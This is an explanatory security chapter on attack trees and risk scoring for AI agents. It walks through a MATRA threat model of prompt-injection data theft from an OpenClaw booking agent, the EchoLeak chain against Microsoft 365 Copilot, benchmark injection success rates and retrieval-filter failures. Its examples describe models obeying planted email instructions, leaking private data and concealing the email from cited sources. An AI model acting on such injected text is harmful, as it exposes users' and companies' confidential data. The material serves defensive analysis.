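The analyst then judges the residual success likelihood, which is how likely the vector is to work given the defences already in place. Another table combines the two ratings into the likelihood of the vector:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
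| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each objective is an OR node, so it takes the score of its highest-scoring vector. The whole attack is an AND node that requires every objective, so it takes the score of the lowest-scoring objective, which is the hardest to achieve.

Finally, the analyst scores likelihood and impact as 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high) and multiplies the two scores. The resulting risk score is 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 or 4 (moderate), 6 (high) or 9 (very high).

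For example, suppose the email injection and each exit need moderate skill. The malicious customer has low capability, so the fit is moderate. Nothing in the default deployment hinders these vectors, so residual success is high, and so is the likelihood of each vector. Both objectives therefore have high likelihood. The likelihood of the theft is the lower of the two, so it is also high. The theft has a high impact, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

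MATRA's developers scored the theft in three configurations:

| Configuration | Steering the agent | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 9 (very high) |
| Sandbox without outside network access | High | High | 9 (very high) |
| Restricted email recipients and cleaned links in answers as well | High | Low | 3 (moderate) |

No configuration makes the agent harder to steer, so all of the improvement comes from restricting the ways data can leave. OpenClaw's documentation likewise says that prompt injection "is not solved" and tells owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

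A score of 3 is also the lowest that any high-impact scenario can have, because likelihood cannot fall below 1. Further defences might make the theft much rarer without changing the score. A fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that two thirds of the risk has gone, because the scores only rank scenarios and do not measure how much riskier one is than another.

The result is sensitive to the skill ratings. If one of the exits needed only low skill, the customer's fit would be high, and the table would give a moderate likelihood and a risk of 6 even with low residual success. The same happens if the attacker is a competitor with moderate capability and the exits need moderate skill. A defence that looks sufficient against one attacker may therefore leave a high risk from another in the same tree.

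Ratings can also change by mistake between stages. In another of the study's scenarios, the agent misreads an instruction and cancels paid bookings. The owners' table rates accidental corruption of the database as a moderate harm, but the risk calculation for this scenario uses a high impact. The result is 2 × 3 = 6, a high risk, instead of 2 × 2 = 4, a moderate risk.

### Why the sandbox alone changes nothing

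A sandbox without network access closes one exit for stolen data. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing*, the sandboxed shell and file tools run inside a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, which has no network connection by default. A shell command in the container therefore cannot contact the attacker's server.

The gateway stays outside the container, however, and in the modelled deployment the tool that sends messages runs there too. The agent can therefore read the records with a shell command inside the container, receive the result as text, and email it to the attacker from outside. The container also needs a connection to the database, because without one the agent could not answer the developer's daily questions. So the customer can extract the records despite the sandbox, and the objective stays high because it takes the rating of its highest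 vector.

The Telegram exits bypass the container, because the data leaves in a web address within the agent's answer to the developer. MATRA's developers treat an image as an exit that needs no click and a link as one that does. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* suggests that this underrates links. The security company found that Telegram's link previews make the same kind of request as a click, so with OpenClaw's default Telegram settings the data leaves as soon as the answer arrives. The default score stays the same, because the image already provides an exit without a click, but a developer who blocked only images would leave an equally easy exit through links. The developer should also clean the links or switch off the previews, which OpenClaw allows.

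Restricting email recipients needs similar care. The attacker is a customer whom the agent is supposed to answer, so a list of approved recipients that includes every customer would not stop this theft. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages across conversations and channels, but the owner can confine it to the current conversation. This restriction would not stop the theft either if the attacker started the conversation. The low rating for this exit is justified only if the agent cannot send a customer anyone else's records, for example because the developer approves each reply.

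The browser also runs outside the container in the modelled deployment, so it is another possible way for data to leave. OpenClaw offers a sandboxed browser, but that browser's container has its own network, so moving the browser there does not by itself stop it from opening an outside address. If the customer had a high likelihood of getting data out through the browser, the score would return to 9, however well the developer had secured email and Telegram.

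A developer who tested each defence separately might conclude that none was worth having. The sandbox on its own leaves the risk at 9, and so does cleaning the links or restricting the recipients. The score falls only when the last good exit closes, so whichever defence the developer adds last appears to cause the whole reduction.

The right defence also depends on the harm. A read-only database account would prevent bookings from being cancelled accidentally, and in the study it reduces that risk from 6 to 3. It would not stop the malicious customer, who only needs to read data. Query time limits would help keep the platform available, but an ordinary query for customer records might finish well within them.

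### Testing the minimum rule

Taking the lowest likelihood among the objectives is simple, but it can overstate the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose the customer has a 0.5 chance of steering the agent and a 0.5 chance of getting the data out. If the two steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule's estimate of 0.5 is twice too high. With five such steps, the rule still gives 0.5, while the product is about 0.03.

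As in the company assistant's tree, though, the two steps may not be independent. If a model that collects the data always sends it too, the chance of theft equals the chance of steering the agent, 0.5, and the minimum is correct. The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities, so the minimum is a cautious estimate at an AND node.

At an OR node, the maximum errs in the opposite direction if the attacker can try several vectors: with two at 0.5 each, the chance of at least one success is 0.75. In a full tree, the two errors partly cancel, and either can be the larger. The following table assumes two objectives, a 0.5 chance for every vector, independence throughout, and an attacker who can try everything:

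| Vectors under each objective | Highest vector, then lowest objective | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

The combined rule overstates the chance of theft when each objective has one vector and understates it when each has two or more. MATRA uses words instead of these numbers, so the table illustrates the rule and is not an estimate for OpenClaw. But assuming repeated attempts is realistic for a customer, who can write to a support address many times.

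Taking the minimum also fails to show some improvements. Once the exits are rated low, making the agent harder to steer leaves the risk score at 3, even though halving the chance of steering the agent would halve the chance of theft if the steps are independent.

### Counting the whole attack surface

MATRA supplements this weakest-link score with a second view that counts all feasible vectors, not just the attacker's best one. The shortened tree has four ways to steer the agent and five exits, giving 4 × 5 = 20 attack paths. In this view the sandbox has an effect, because removing the shell exit leaves 4 × 4 = 16. This doesn't hinder an attacker who knows the best path, but it stops one who knows only how to use the shell, and it leaves the developer fewer exits to close.

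The path count gives an exit that works every time the same weight as one that hardly ever works. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the vectors. Splitting the email exit into replies and new messages would raise the count from 20 to 24 without giving the attacker any new ability. The count is therefore most useful for comparing configurations of one system in the same tree, and is a poor basis for comparing trees built by different analysts.

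The two views can lead to different decisions. A developer who expects a capable attacker targeting the customer database should rely mainly on the weakest-link score, because that attacker will look for the best path. Removing vectors is worthwhile against many opportunists who each try a familiar trick, even if the score stays at 9.

### How far to trust the ratings

MATRA's developers acknowledge that the scores depend on expert judgement. Test results could replace some of that judgement, but they need careful interpretation. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), Claude consistently resisted a planted instruction to send out data, but the test covered only one such scenario. An analyst might use this result to lower the residual success of every injection vector from high to moderate. The customer's default risk would then fall from 9 to 6 if the vectors required moderate skill.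 If the email vector required only low skill, the combination table would still give a high likelihood, and the risk would stay at 9.

User reports are another source of evidence. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, of which 162 concerned security, and on security issues from the project's GitHub pages. The researchers identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. An analyst can use these counts to decide which leaves to look for, but not to estimate their likelihood, because nobody knows how many attacks failed or went unnoticed, and people may report some problems more readily than others.

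Official records of flaws could be even less help with the malicious customer. OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection unless they show that the attacker got past a real barrier such as authentication or the sandbox. In the default deployment, the customer doesn't need to get past either. The theft uses the agent's permissions to read the database and send email, just as the developer granted them.

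MATRA's developers name completeness as the second limit. Their trees for theft all begin with steering the model, so they cover injection but omit attacks that bypass the model. An outsider who found the gateway open to the internet without authentication, or who obtained the database password elsewhere, would not need to inject anything. The company assistant's tree has a separate branch for an exposed store, and a full tree for the booking platform would need one too. Adding Schneier's "unknown attack" leaf would at least remind the analyst that the tree may have gaps.

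The two objectives also leave no obvious place for a defence that limits what the agent can read. Suppose the developer gave the agent a database account that could read only the records of the customer whose email it was answering. The customer could still steer the agent and receive an email from it, but the email could not contain anyone else's records. An analyst can represent this defence by adding a third objective under the AND node, reaching the private data, which is the first of Willison's three conditions. With that objective rated low, the risk would be 3 even if every exit stayed open.

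The third limit is that the case study covers a single agent with a single owner. OpenClaw 2.0 has since added shared sessions, which let several people work with the same agent. Help Net Security reports that the controls on these sessions are not a security boundary. A team that uses shared sessions would have to add the other participants to the data-flow diagram as threat sources and draw the attack tree branches that start with them.

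## EchoLeak: prompt injection by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, had a weakness similar to the one in MATRA's fictional booking platform. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

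Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft the same month. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. It finished the fix that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on June 11, 2025.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). They differed only in how they rated the flaw's consequences. Both gave it 3.9 for exploitability, the highest possible value.

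Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Victims would have had little chance of noticing an attack, so the conclusion that none occurred depends mainly on what Microsoft could see.

### The chain as a sequential AND

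Aim's attack needs six steps to succeed in order:

- Goal: obtain private data from an employee's Copilot session (sequential AND)
  - Step 1: an outsider's email arrives and gets past the injection filter
  - Step 2: retrieval selects the email when the employee later asks a question
  - Step 3: the model follows the instructions in the email
  - Step 4: the model puts private data into a web address in its answer
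  - Step 5: the display automatically loads an image from that address
  - Step 6: a permitted Microsoft service relays the request to the attacker's server

In the company assistant's tree, steps 1 and 2 correspond to leaf *a*, step 3 to leaf *b*, and steps 4 to 6 to leaf *d*, the automatically loaded image.

Microsoft's protection at step 1 was a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from the model. It missed Aim's email. In the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of training data. Real injections vary so much in subject, tone and language that a classifier needs a great many examples.

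At step 2, nothing separated outsiders' text from the company's own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The employee had to ask Copilot about something the email appeared to cover, but did not have to open the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff leave as an example. Aim made a match more likely by covering several common workplace topics in one email.

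Once the email was in the model's input, the only protection at step 3 was the model's ability to tell instructions from data. The model could leak anything else in that input, including earlier messages in the chat and files that Copilot had retrieved. The damage therefore depended on what the employee was working on.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the data had to leave through the displayed answer. Microsoft's filter for step 4 removed external links from answers, but it recognised only some ways of writing a link. It also missed some ways of embedding an image, which let Aim get the data out without the user clicking anything.

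The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would not contact it directly. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral classify this relay as server-side request forgery, which was also part of the later SearchLeak attack.

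Aim's email also got Copilot to omit the email from the sources named in the answer. The theft works without this concealment, so it is not part of the minimal attack path. It would be a necessary step in a tree whose goal was to steal the data unnoticed.

### Repairs that break the chain

Because the chain is an AND node, the defender can stop it by making any one step impossible, however many emails the attacker sends. Making a step less likely, for example with a better classifier, is much less effective against an attacker who can keep trying. If the classifier misses one planted email in ten and every other step always works, each email has a 10% chance of succeeding. With 20 different emails and independent classifier mistakes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

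Aim found several ways to get the data out, so the full tree has an OR node near the end:

- Get the data out through the answer (OR)
  - A link that the employee clicks
  - An image that loads automatically, with a relay (OR)
    - A SharePoint service, if the employee has accepted an invitation to the attacker's site
    - A Teams service, with no action by the employee

A repair can therefore break the six-step chain and still leave another attack open:

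| Repair | Effect on the six-step chain | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Train a better injection classifier | Makes step 1 less likely | The same chain, with more emails |
| Keep outsiders' emails out of answers about internal matters | Breaks step 2 | Questions about the outsider's email itself |
| Label outside text as data | Makes step 3 less likely | The same chain |
| Remove every external address from answers | Breaks step 4 | Exits other than the answer, if the assistant has any |
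| Stop loading images automatically | Breaks step 5 | A link that the employee clicks |
| Close the Teams relay | Breaks step 6 | The SharePoint relay or a link |

Reddy and Gujral similarly compare eight defences by reasoning from published accounts instead of experiments. In their table, they credit two defences, labelling outside text and restricting its retrieval, with stopping the model from misusing private data, but mark both as failing to prevent the theft. An attack tree makes this inconsistency easy to spot, because in a sequential AND, a defence that reliably stops a necessary step also prevents the theft.

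On restricted retrieval, the paper's text is more convincing than its table. According to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown outsiders are never used to answer questions about internal projects. Ordinary code can enforce that rule. The table's pessimistic assessment of labels is reasonable, because the model may ignore them.

A fix blocks a step only if it has no gaps. Microsoft's link filter was meant to block step 4 but stopped only some versions of it. The content security policy also failed, even though it used a list of permitted sites, which is usually safer than a list of forbidden patterns. A defender has to check what each permitted service can be made to do, as well as who owns it.

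The most complete fixes also remove useful functions. Employees have good reasons to ask questions that draw on both a supplier's emails and their own company's files, and a strict rule at step 2 would prevent this. Removing external addresses from answers is a smaller loss when the assistant's users mostly need internal documents.

### The cost of an attack without an account or a click

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email them, so the attacker does not have to steal a password, bribe an employee or get a job at the company. In an attack tree, each of these would be another leaf under the AND node, with its own cost and chance of failure.

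Most of the cost of EchoLeak was in finding the chain. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. If such research cost $150,000 (an invented figure), an attacker would spend all of it on a single target, but only about $150 per target across 1,000 targets, plus the negligible cost of the emails. Someone who obtained a finished chain from its discoverer might pay much less.

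An analyst should therefore include discovery in the leaf's cost if the attacker has to find a new flaw, but not if the attacker can use a known flaw that the company has not repaired. Microsoft's repair protected every customer at once, so an attacker who wanted to continue would have had to pay for new research.

Avoiding the click mainly raises the likelihood of success. If one employee in ten clicks a suspicious link, an attacker who needs the click must reach ten times as many people for the same number of successes, and any of the extra recipients might report the email. Aim's team first built a version that needed a click, then one that needed an accepted invitation, and finally one that needed neither.

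The severity scores reflect this too. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a later Copilot flaw with the same one-line description as EchoLeak. That flaw requires some action by the user and scores 7.1. Under the CVSS formula, the user action accounts for half of the 2.2-point difference between the scores. The other half comes from a difference in scope, meaning whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component.

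This "zero-click" attack still requires the victim to do something. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account the email reaches the model only when the employee asks a question that matches it, so an employee who rarely uses Copilot is a poor target.

### How often models follow planted text

Aim showed that step 3 was possible, but an analyst also needs to know how likely it is. The best evidence comes from testing many injections against many models.

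*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, from October 2025, tested agents that could search a company's knowledge base and fetch web pages. The knowledge base contained a secret about a fictional project. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post containing hidden instructions to find the secret and send it out with a web request. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the researchers' server.

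The researchers wrote 89 attacks and tested each in 12 versions, including the unaltered original, for a total of 1,068 attacks per model. They tried each version once on each model, with no defences beyond those built in. The success rate was 72.4% for Grok 4, 29.1% for Mercury, 6.0% for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.1. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked the secret.

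The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and how often attacks succeeded, but models from the same company tended to have similar rates. They suggest that safety training matters more than size, and point to OpenAI's practice of training models to give instructions from tools a low priority.

Disguising the planted text made the attacks less successful, because the text was harder for the models to follow. This result may not hold for a product like Copilot, where a disguise could also help the text get past a classifier.

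These rates also cover more than step 3, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the data got out. They sent the agent straight to the planted page, so the text always entered the model's input. In the company assistant's tree, the rate is therefore the probability of *b* and *c* together, given *a*. Multiplying it by a separate probability for the exit would count the exit twice.

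More recent tests often allow the attacker several attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and The Decoder reports later ones from the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests. Some of the later figures come from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan also ran a large public competition in indirect injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe.

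| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 5.5% |
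| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |

Attack success against Opus 4.6 varied enormously with the setting. More attempts also helped the attacker, but less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt against the screen-controlling agent, the attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, rather than 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to break, while nearly every attempt failed in others. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one.

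Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser. This is strong evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Even if 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Sol both resisted direct injection better than indirect injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat well but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The lower figure is more relevant to EchoLeak, which is an indirect injection.

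Laboratories also count success in different ways. In a test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. If there were ten environments and the attacker succeeded once in each of five, the reported rate would be 0.5% (5 of 1,000 attacks), although the attacker had succeeded in half of the environments. For a theft that needs to work only once, the share of environments in which the attacker succeeds is usually more informative.

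### From a benchmark to a deployed product

A benchmark rate is an average over the attacks the testers chose, whereas a real attacker will use the one that works best. In the web-search study, Hermes 4 405B had an attack success rate of 0.1%, or one success in 1,068 attacks. An attacker who knew which attack had succeeded would reuse it, and its chance of working again might be far higher than 0.1%.

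An attacker who can buy the same assistant can also practise on it without alerting the target. In tests, defences did much worse against adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to a defence, than results against fixed attacks had suggested.

Claude Code's auto mode had resisted every attempt in the test by Trajectory Labs. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts, too few to give a precise rate. His attack ran code of his choosing, and he did not test data theft.

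Benchmarks can reduce this problem by using more realistic attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, places injections based on real-world attack chains in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. As a security vendor, it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its results are a good reason not to set the leaf's likelihood to zero.

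The surrounding product can raise or lower the rate. A classifier may block text that the model would have followed, and a strict display may stop the data from leaving, but a product may also give the model more tools or more untrusted text than the benchmark did. Companies also replace their models often, so a rate measured on an earlier model may no longer apply to the same product. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 since the Opus 5 tests, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses new injection results for it.

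An analyst can represent this uncertainty by giving the leaf a range. Suppose an attacker emails 100 employees, retrieval selects the email for 30 of them, and every remaining step except step 3 is certain to work. If the model follows the text 2% of the time, the attacker steals data from 0.6 employees on average. At 70%, the average is 21. If the company removes external addresses from answers and the assistant has no other way to send data out, the average is zero at both ends of the range.

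## Retrieval filters that return documents they should withhold

When a retrieval filter fails, the data appears in an ordinary answer to a logged-in user, so the attacker doesn't need a hidden channel to send it out, as EchoLeak did. Blocking external addresses and images would therefore not help. In the company assistant's tree, this is the path {*e*, *f*}, which combines a login with a filter that lets through a document it should withhold.

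### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and files. In November 2024, Microsoft began letting them add a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing items with a chosen label. Copilot may still link to such an item, but it should not summarise the content. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". With the rule working, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents.

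In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, which it should have excluded. The exclusion rule failed in the Sent Items and Drafts folders because of what Microsoft called a "code issue". Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent emails presumably include whole threads, and so some incoming messages.

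The first reports came on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers, and perhaps 34 or more for others. Its starting date is unknown, and Office365ITPros could not tell whether the error had always existed or had come with a later change. It remarks that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test.

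In a statement for ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the user had written the emails and that the fault gave nobody information they weren't already authorised to see. This is Microsoft's own account, but it is plausible because a person's sent emails and drafts are normally in their own mailbox.

The fault was therefore not data exfiltration. The DLP rule keeps text from the assistant even if the user may read it, whereas a retrieval filter withholds text that the user may not read. Either can fail because the software skips a correct rule in some places. If a retrieval filter fails this way, one person can receive another's documents.

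### How a filter works in a shared store

A software company may keep the documents of many customers, known as tenants, in one vector store because a separate system for each would cost more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes retrieval from such a store as "a search that does not know who is asking", so the filter has to limit the results according to who the user is.

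The application enforces document permissions in two stages. When the software cuts a document into pieces for the store, it copies the document's permissions onto each piece. Microsoft's indexing tool for SharePoint, for example, saves the permissions as metadata with each indexed document. When a user asks a question, the application sends the search service a token from the login system that proves the user's identity. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, then looks up the user's groups, builds a filter from them and adds it to the query. A document passes if its permissions list includes the user or any of the user's groups. If the service cannot check the permissions, it returns an error and no results.

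The service can apply the filter before or after it searches for similar text, and the order matters. Suppose one vector store holds six pieces of text from two customers, Ash and Birch. An employee of Ash asks, "What notice period is in our cleaning contract?", and the assistant requests the two closest pieces. The similarity scores are invented.

| Piece | Owner | Text | Similarity to the question |
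|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch | Cleaning contract: 30 days' notice | 0.93 |
| 2 | Birch | Changes to the cleaning contract | 0.90 |
| 3 | Ash | Cleaning contract: 90 days' notice | 0.88 |
| 4 | Birch | Cleaning invoices | 0.81 |
| 5 | Ash | Renewal of the cleaning contract | 0.77 |
| 6 | Ash | Holiday policy | 0.30 |

Without a filter, the search returns pieces 1 and 2. The assistant then tells Ash's employee that the notice period is 30 days, which discloses Birch's terms and is wrong for Ash.

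A filter applied after the search removes both pieces, which protects Birch's data but leaves the employee without an answer. The search can compensate by fetching more pieces than it needs. If it fetches four, piece 3 passes the filter, and if it fetches five, pieces 3 and 5 do. A filter applied before the search leaves only Ash's three pieces to compare, so the search returns 3 and 5 without fetching extra pieces.

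Engineers measure this with recall, the share of the correct results that a search finds. Here the correct results are pieces 3 and 5, so recall is 0% when the filter runs after a search for two pieces, 50% when it runs after a search for four, and 100% when it runs before the search.

Whichever order the developer chooses, the filter must run before any text enters the model's input. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the model may leak anything it receives. Telling the model not to mention other customers' documents is therefore no substitute for a filter.

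### Four ways for a filter to fail

Leaf *f* in the company assistant's tree can now become an OR node with four children:

- *f*: the search gives the user text that this user should not read (OR)
  - *f1*: one code path has no filter
  - *f2*: the user or the model controls the value that the filter checks
  - *f3*: the copied permissions are out of date
  - *f4*: the source document was shared too widely

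Open WebUI, an AI platform that organisations run on their own servers, had five code paths for turning a reference to a file or document collection into a search. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2729*, three of them searched the vector store without checking whether the user had access, so anyone with an account could extract text from other people's files. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5 and was fixed in version 0.9.0 (OSV's *CVE-2026-44560*, 2026). An attacker would probably have to search for such a path, whereas ordinary questions were enough to trigger the Copilot fault.

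An application can also cause this failure by omitting the user's token. Early preview versions of Azure AI Search then returned every document if the application itself had permission to search. In November 2025, Microsoft changed the service to withhold protected documents when the token is missing. The same mistake now causes missing results, which users are likely to complain about, rather than a leak they may never notice.

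A filter can be present on every path and still check the wrong identity. In one method that Microsoft describes, the application passes the name of a user or group to the search as plain text. This is safe if the name comes from the login session. If it comes from the user's browser, the user may be able to change it. If the model fills it in when it calls a search tool, a prompt injection may defeat the filter by getting the model to write a different name. A related mistake is to run the search under the agent's own account, which may have access to every tenant's data.

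Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building LLM applications in Java, that let users alter a filter's logic through the values they supplied. The flaw resembles SQL injection and has the same kind of remedy. In Open WebUI, the user's own software could name the files to attach to a chat, and the server did not check whether the user was allowed to read them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70487* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 5.3, which is lower than the score for the missing filter only because the attack is more complex, since the attacker has to know the ID of another user's file. Exploiting either flaw requires deliberately tampering with a request.

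The second Open WebUI flaw affected versions from 0.8.8 until 0.11.0, so an operator who had installed 0.9.0 to fix the missing filter was still exposed to it.

Out-of-date permissions can expose documents in ordinary use. If the software copies permissions every midnight and the personnel department withdraws a manager's access to a salary file at nine in the morning, the assistant may still quote the file to the manager for the next 15 hours. Microsoft warns of such a lag in Azure AI Search. However, the service looks up a user's groups at the time of the question, so removing the manager from a group may take effect sooner than changing the file's permissions. Microsoft also notes that the service uses sensitivity labels as they were at the last indexing run. Retrieved text may also stay in a chat after the user has lost access to the source document.

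### When the filter is right and the permissions are wrong

The last child, *f4*, is a failure of the permissions rather than the filter. Microsoft states that Copilot only surfaces company data that the user has permission to view, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended, for instance because a colleague once shared a site with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's members for years.

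*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, told John that the company had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells protection against such leaks.

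According to Bargury, companies used to rely on friction. An employee could have found the restructuring plan by searching hundreds of shared folders, but few people had the patience. An assistant does the search in seconds. In an attack tree, the file was always reachable, but the assistant reduces the effort for that leaf from days of work to one question. An employee may even retrieve the file unintentionally by asking a harmless question.

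Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The software vendor CoreView ran the survey, which measures concern rather than how often leaks happen.

The remedy is to correct the sharing permissions, and a company can start with the worst cases. Microsoft offers a weekly check of a company's 100 most active SharePoint sites, which flags sensitive files and links open to everyone. A forgotten site with an old salary file might not be among the 100. Administrators can also hide whole sites from Copilot while they review permissions.

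The effort and money an attacker needs for this route depend mostly on leaf *e*, the login. Employees already have one. In a product that serves many customers, an outsider may be able to get one by buying a subscription. If permissions are out of date or a file is overshared, *f* then takes almost no effort. The analyst should also include accidents as a source of risk, as MATRA does, because these two failures can disclose data to people who never meant to obtain it.

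### How well filters work in tests

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested a filter on three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They wrote 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Retrieval returned at least one forbidden piece for 98 to 100% of these questions without the filter and for none with it.

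The first figure comes from questions that all aimed at forbidden material, so it is not the leak rate in normal use. The second figure depends on assumptions that rule out most of the failures in the tree. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies each user's tenant correctly, that a document's owner never changes and that the database applies the filter correctly. Their result is good evidence that a filter works when the software applies it to every search with the right identity and permissions, but it does not show how often real software fails to do so.

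The check was tested in two places, the user's own software and the server. When the user's software was responsible for calling the filtered search, nothing leaked in the test, but a tampered copy could call an unfiltered search instead. The user cannot skip the check when it runs on the server. Running the whole exchange there added about three seconds per answer, mainly because of the extra round trip when the model used a tool. The filter itself added only about 19 milliseconds, while the rented model took three to seven seconds to respond.

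*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often filters fail. It simulated bugs in filters that application code applies after the search, and two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked. When the database PostgreSQL enforced the rule on each row, none did. If each query had an independent 0.2% chance of leaking, a company with 1,000 queries a day would have about an 86% chance of at least one leak on any given day. But that rate is based on only two leaks and depends on which bugs were simulated. Even if both designs leaked equally often, two leaks would both come from the application's filters about one time in four. A better reason to prefer the database is that its rule also covers code paths whose developers forgot about permissions.

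### What stricter filtering costs

The 19 milliseconds leave out the main cost of filtering after the search, which is missing results. Arceo and Narsing tested this with a database that could not filter during the search. The software fetched five times as many pieces as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones:

| Pieces in the store | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
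| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Nothing leaked at any store size, but in the largest store the search found almost none of what the user was entitled to see. The data was synthetic, and the drop would probably be less steep in a real store, where a customer's questions tend to match that customer's own documents. Missing documents can still be serious. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, give the example of a hospital, where missing a record that the doctor is allowed to read could change a treatment decision.

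Filtering doesn't always make answers worse. In another of Arceo and Narsing's tests, where the tenants' documents were very similar, filtering raised the share of relevant pieces among the top five results from 20% to 43%. Other tenants' text had been crowding out the right pieces, as Birch's contract did in the example.

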